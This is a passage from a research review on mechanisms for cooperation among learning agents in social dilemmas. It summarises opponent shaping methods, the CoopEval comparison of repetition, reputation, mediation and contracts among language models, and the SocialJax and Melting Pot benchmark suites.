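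When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA tries to remove this inconsistency, while SOS, another successor, mixes LOLA with a more stable method that has convergence guarantees.

### M-FOS: shaping over a whole training run

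*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS, 2022) drops several of LOLA's requirements by treating the co-player's training as a larger game, in which each move is a choice of policy for the next batch of episodes. The co-player learns from those episodes, and the M-FOS agent sees the result and chooses again. It is trained to maximize its reward over all the batches, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find a good shaping strategy.

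M-FOS doesn't need to differentiate through the co-player's learning algorithm or assume in advance how it learns. It also optimises beyond the next learning step. But it has to train against co-players that repeatedly start learning from scratch, which is easy to arrange in a simulation and much harder with someone else's deployed agent.

Better shaping doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS agents commonly learn to exploit independent learners, but two M-FOS agents trained together learn to reciprocate. Even LOLA earned a joint reward of only −2.82 with an independent learner, compared with −2.08 for two LOLA agents.

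### Predicting responses instead of learning

*Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires less knowledge of the co-player. A reciprocal Q-augmentation (RQA) agent learns only from its own reward. It predicts how its co-player will respond to each of its possible actions, but not how the co-player learns. It also estimates its own future reward for every pair of actions, then swaps the two players' roles in that estimate to judge what the outcome would be worth in the co-player's position.

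The agent trains two policies. The cooperative policy maximises its own value plus a multiple of the swapped value, and the other maximises its own value minus a multiple of it. In a single round of the running example, with a multiple of 1, the cooperative policy's objective values cooperating with a cooperator at −1 − 1 = −2 and defecting at 0 − 3 = −3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −3 and defecting −4. Cooperating is worth more in both cases, so the cooperative policy acts like an altruistic preference based on self-reference, even though the agent's reward is unchanged.

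It is also just as exploitable. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, the always-cooperative version averaged 0.7 against an independent PPO learner, which got 3.7. RQA avoids this by switching policies. The agent keeps a running total of how much less the co-player's actions are worth to it than a cooperator's would be. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperation.

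With switching, the same pairing earned a total of 5.99 out of a possible 6, while two PPO learners earned 2. Since one-sided defection yields only 4 in total, both agents must have been cooperating almost all the time. Switching worked even while the RQA agent was still learning its two policies. In a small version of Cleanup, though, switching led to more beam attacks. The total was 16, compared with 18 for the always-cooperative version and 14 for two PPO learners, but the results varied too much over five runs to rank the three with confidence.

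RQA still requires access to the full state and the co-player's actions, and both agents must have the same actions and the same kind of payoffs. One of its training formulas also averages over the co-player's policy, so an agent without access to that policy would have to estimate it. Morri and colleagues tested only two-player games, where an agent knows who defected and can direct its response at that player. In a larger group, an agent that stops cooperating to punish one defector usually hurts the cooperators as well.

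## Which mechanism works best in direct comparison?

Contracts with payments did best in the broadest direct comparison so far, followed by mediators. But the agents were prompted language models playing small matrix games. There is much less evidence about trained reinforcement learners.

Tewolde and colleagues compared the mechanisms using their benchmark, CoopEval, and describe the comparison as the first of its kind. They say earlier studies each tested a single mechanism in one or two dilemmas. This is slightly overstated, since Zhu and colleagues ran commitments, mediators and contracts on the same games, but no earlier study covered as much.

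### Four games, six models

CoopEval uses four social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma has the running example's payoffs with 3 added to each.
- In the public goods game, each of three players can contribute 1. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits the total equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by 1 therefore pays until both sellers reach 2.
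- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. A partner who keeps the returns from a trusting investor gets 20, and the investor gets 0.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all released in 2024 or 2025. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and ran each matchup three times. Each model output a probability for each action, and the program sampled an action from those probabilities.

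Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. To reduce the role of chance, the experiment always ran for 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight.

Under the reputation mechanism, partners change every round. In the first-order version, each model receives its partner's recent moves. The higher-order version adds what that partner's earlier partners had done before they met it, and so on. Neither version labels anyone good or bad, so each model has to evaluate the record itself.

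Mediation and contracts need someone to design them, and CoopEval leaves this to the players:

1. Each player proposes a design. A mediator proposal names the action to play for each possible number of delegating players. A contract proposal attaches a payment to each action, which the player either collects from the others or pays to them.
2. Each player approves or rejects every proposal. The one with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.
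3. Under mediation, each player then delegates or acts for itself. Under a contract, each player decides whether to sign, and the payments apply only if everyone signs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract that pays 1 for cooperating and charges 1 for defecting has the same effect as a fine of 2 for defecting.

### The same threat in four forms

Tewolde and colleagues use one idea to prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. Players follow an agreed plan and return to the original game's bad equilibrium if anyone departs from it. Under repetition, the players carry out this threat themselves. A mediator carries it out for them by cooperating only if everyone has delegated to it. A contract instead penalizes departures from the plan, and players fall back on defection only if they fail to adopt the contract.

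The threat is strong at the settings used. With a continuation probability of 0.8, all future rounds together are worth 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4 present rounds. If defection lasts forever once it starts, a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 immediately and loses 4 over later rounds. A seller who undercuts gains 1 and loses 12, and a partner who keeps the investor's money gains 10 and loses 24.

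The proof for reputation assumes that players have more information than the other proofs do. Players must see the whole history, including their partners' earlier partners, to tell a defector from someone who was punishing one. With a shortened or first-order record, the paper proves only a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that players would not carry out.

### Results by mechanism and game

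The table shows the share of the possible gain that the models achieved, averaged over all models, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Contract payments add up to zero, so they don't inflate the averages.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
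| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, first-order | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, higher-order | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed in just about a fifth of public goods games.

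Contracts outperform mediation overall almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts average 78% and mediation 77%. The public goods game has three players, and all three must delegate for mediation to work, because two contributors get back only what they put in. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. If two of six models are unreliable, at least one of them appears in 56% of random pairs and 70% of random trios. A contract also needs everyone's consent, but the models signed winning contracts more consistently than they delegated. Under a good contract, each player can see that cooperating is in its interest without predicting what the others will do.

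Repetition did best in the Trust Game, where many contract proposals were too weak. A contract in that game must move a payoff of at least 10 from a defector to a cooperator to make cooperating safe for both players, compared with just over 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For five of the six models, only 50 to 67% of proposals supported cooperation, compared with 83% for Claude.

Contracts could also leave a cooperative model worse off than if everyone had defected. In the public goods game, Claude averaged a payoff of 0.85 under contracts, compared with 1 under universal defection, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's payoff varied greatly between repetitions, so the size of its loss is uncertain.

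Tewolde and colleagues also ran the Stag Hunt as a check, and the ranking nearly reversed. The average payoff, out of a maximum of 5, was 4.96 with first-order reputation, 4.89 with higher-order reputation, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with mediation and 4.33 with contracts, against 3.67 without a mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen gained little or nothing from contracts. Nobody gains by betraying a cooperator in this game, so negotiating payments may only give weaker models more ways to make mistakes.

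The comparison also favours contracts and mediation because it assumes they are enforced perfectly and at no cost. Repetition needs no enforcer, so it may compare better in practice than its 59% in the table indicates.

### Why changing partners hurt

Cooperation fell from 59% of the possible gain to 32% when partners changed every round. The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which removes much of the reason to earn a good reputation.

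The first round matters too, because early defections go on everyone's record. Under the reputation mechanism, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected in 50 to 100% of opening moves in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma.

Higher-order information lowered the average from 32% to 23%, even though it shows whether a partner defected out of greed or in retaliation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, cope better with simple records. The drop is clear in the Trust Game and the public goods game, but the evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma is mixed. Higher-order reputation did better there in two of five settings with different history lengths and continuation probabilities.

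With first-order reputation, the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell as the continuation probability rose, from 1.54 at 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9. A good reputation should be worth more when the game is likely to last longer, so the models' choices don't seem to reflect future rewards in the way the theorem assumes.

CoopEval is weak evidence against reputation systems in general because it gives players raw histories and no assessment rule. The systems that worked best among reinforcement learners had a shared rule, a reward for being well regarded, or evaluations that the agents learned from experience.

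### Selection for high payoffs

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned the most. All six models start with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplies each model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. A model that always earned 0.1 more than another would therefore end up about 22,000 times as common.

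Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average gain from 7% to 2%. With a mechanism, it almost eliminated defection. The average gain rose from 59% to 99% under repetition and reached about 100% under both mediation and contracts. The paper doesn't apply this test to reputation, because partners rotate and each matchup therefore has no fixed payoff.

Contracts outperform the other mechanisms mainly when some players are weak or erratic. The difference nearly disappears once selection has removed those players.

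The simulation is a limited test of robustness, though, because it only selects among six fixed models. If none of them exploits a mechanism, selection can't produce a model that does, whereas a reinforcement learner might find an exploit by trial and error.

### Would trained agents give the same ranking?

Tewolde and colleagues used language models because one model can read the rules of any mechanism and play. They argue that a reinforcement learner must be built for a particular mechanism, so it is hard to say what "the same" agent would be under another one. This is right about trained policies, since a network without an output for voting can't vote on a contract. The argument is less convincing for learning algorithms, because an experimenter can add a delegate action to one copy of a game and a contract stage to another, then train the same algorithm on both. Comparison is still difficult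 when a method, such as MOCA, changes the training procedure as well as the game, and MOCA's conflicting results show how much such details can matter.

The two kinds of experiment differ in several other ways:

| | CoopEval | Typical test with trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The prompt states them | Agents discover them by trial and error |
| Learning | None between games | Up to hundreds of millions of steps |
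| Cooperation | One action | A policy over many steps |
| Others' conduct | An exact list of moves | Whatever is visible nearby |
| Contract terms | A payment for each action | A payment for an event, such as clearing waste |

A language model can work out a suitable contract from the payoffs before it has played a round, whereas a reinforcement learner in Cleanup first has to discover that cleaning the river makes apples grow. The language model may also recognise the game. Tewolde and colleagues hid the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, but in an answer reproduced in the paper, Gemini still identified the Prisoner's Dilemma and derived the dominant move.

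There is still some reason to expect a similar ranking among learners. A large enough fine makes cooperating better whatever the partner does, so gradient steps lead towards cooperation as soon as the contract is in force. Delegating to a good mediator does better than defecting only when the partner sometimes delegates too, and in repeated games, cooperating does better than defecting only if the partner already reciprocates. But this argument assumes the players have already agreed on a suitable contract, which is easy for language models but hard for learners.

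CoopEval covers only matrix games. In a spatial game, a mediator would have to play a whole policy for the agents that delegate to it, and a contract would need a reliable way to detect the conduct it pays for. CoopEval also leaves out norms, gifts, reward exchange and social preferences, though the paper lists gifting and sequential dilemmas as possible extensions.

### What SocialJax compares

Results for trained agents are rarely comparable across papers. Papers differ in whether they report the sum or the mean of rewards and whether they count transfers or fines. Baselines also often perform differently when another group reimplements them, as LIO's conflicting results in Cleanup show.

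SocialJax addresses part of this problem by putting nine environments and several algorithms in one code base. It includes social value orientation (SVO) and reward exchange, so it offers a direct comparison of two of the eight groups. Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of SVO and tried five levels of exchange, from none to a common reward.

The suite includes Cleanup, the Coin Game, Mushrooms, three maps of Commons Harvest, and three new games. In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or gold with others for 8 each. In Gift Refinement, a token turns into three when an agent gives it away. In the Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the mixture they hold.

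The table shows mean returns. "Partial exchange" gives the highest of the results at the three intermediate levels. The last column, converted from the paper's exchange ratios, gives the largest share of its own reward that each agent could keep while the group still reached 95% of its best return across all levels.

| Environment | Own reward | Partial exchange | Common reward | SVO at 90° | Share kept |
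|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 163 | 164 | 162 | 67% |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 393 | 420 | 255 | 14% |
| Commons Harvest, closed | 71 | 323 | 338 | 310 | 18% |
| Commons Harvest, partnership | 69 | 328 | 342 | 234 | 18% |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,780 | 970 | 1,411 | 25% |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 | 648 | 44% |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 415 | 398 | 401 | 33% |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 342 | 505 | 228 | 20% |
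| Arena | 144 | 260 | 227 | 53 | 33–40% |

(The paper gives the number of agents in the Arena as four in one place and five in another, hence the range.)

Partial exchange beat SVO in every environment, though barely in the Coin Game and Mushrooms. The Arena result is suspicious, because fully altruistic agents earned much less than selfish ones. That gap seems more likely to come from a training failure or a difference in scoring than from altruism itself.

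The Coin Game result closely matches the two-thirds limit for the running example, which has almost the same costs and benefits. The return was 162, almost the maximum, when agents kept exactly two thirds of their reward, but only 93 when they kept 80%.

Gift Refinement fits less well. Agents reached the best return only with a common reward, which Guo and colleagues attribute to a strong incentive to free-ride. But at the middle level of exchange, another agent's reward already counts half as much as an agent's own, so giving a token away should be worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the giver, while keeping it is worth 1. Yet the return was 299, compared with 505 under a common reward. Difficulty in learning to give therefore explains the result better than an incentive to free-ride.

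Some of SocialJax's results also disagree with the thresholds that Willis and colleagues estimated for reward exchange. Both studies found that agents could keep about a quarter of their reward in Cleanup. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues estimated that agents could keep up to roughly 30%, while agents on SocialJax's open map needed a common reward. Apples grow back more slowly in SocialJax, which may explain the difference. In Mushrooms, reward exchange helped in SocialJax but not in the study by Willis and colleagues.

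Agents can also score higher on a measure of cooperation while earning less reward. In the open version of Commons Harvest, SVO agents left about 38 apples on the map and agents with a common reward left about 24, so SVO looks more sustainable. But the SVO agents collected far less, because they left apples for others and nobody ate them.

### Too few runs

Many spatial experiments use five training runs per setting, and the climate-policy study used three. If every run of one method beats every run of the other, a standard two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 0.1 with three runs per method and about 0.008 with five. Any overlap between the two sets of results makes the p-value higher.

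In Cleanup, the return was 1,780 with a standard deviation of 340 at the middle level of exchange, and 1,310 with a standard deviation of 410 at the next level. Guo and colleagues don't say how many runs these figures cover, and the sample settings in the paper specify one random seed.

Long training times are one reason for the small numbers, and SocialJax shortens them. It runs a billion steps of the Coin Game in under three hours, compared with an estimated 150 and 1,300 hours for the two public training programs for Melting Pot. Melting Pot is the older suite from which most of these environments come.

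### Melting Pot and its contests

Melting Pot tests whether agents can cooperate with partners they have never met. According to Du and colleagues, this requires an agent to reciprocate with cooperative partners, resist those that try to exploit it, and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. Most results in the mechanism literature come from agents that trained together, so they don't measure how well agents cooperate with new partners.

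*Melting Pot Contest* reports on a 2023 contest that used the suite to measure how well entrants' agents adapted to new partners. One aim was to build consensus on how to measure cooperation, according to the organisers' page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*. The contest ranked entries by mean focal return, the average reward of the submitted agents. This measure excludes other agents' rewards, so an agent that exploits its partners can score well. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the rewards of the top 12 teams' agents with those of the background agents they met, and concludes that evaluations of cooperative intelligence need other measures too.

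Perception in the contest was also easier than Melting Pot's designers had intended. The suite normally shows each agent an 88 by 88 pixel image covering 11 by 11 cells. Guo and colleagues report that all academic entrants shrank this to one pixel per cell, and SocialJax skips images and gives agents the grid directly. Both simplifications save computation, but they could inflate the results of mechanisms such as reputation and norms, which depend on recognising who did what.

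Published scores for Melting Pot 2.0, the current version, are a poor baseline for new work because the developers haven't released the code for the algorithms that produced them. Guo and colleagues therefore compared only training speed.

Neither suite covers most of the mechanisms. SocialJax has reward exchange but no contracts, mediators or reputation systems. Giving in Gift Refinement is part of the game rather than an added mechanism. Contracts and mediators are hard to add to Melting Pot because an entrant controls only its own agents, and the background agents cannot sign a contract or delegate a decision. An entrant can still use social preferences, shaping or reward exchange during training, as long as the resulting policy works without them.

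The Concordia Contest applies the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes it as a test of whether agents keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners in new social situations. Like Melting Pot, it compares agents, whereas CoopEval also compares mechanisms. There is still no equivalent of CoopEval for trained reinforcement learners.
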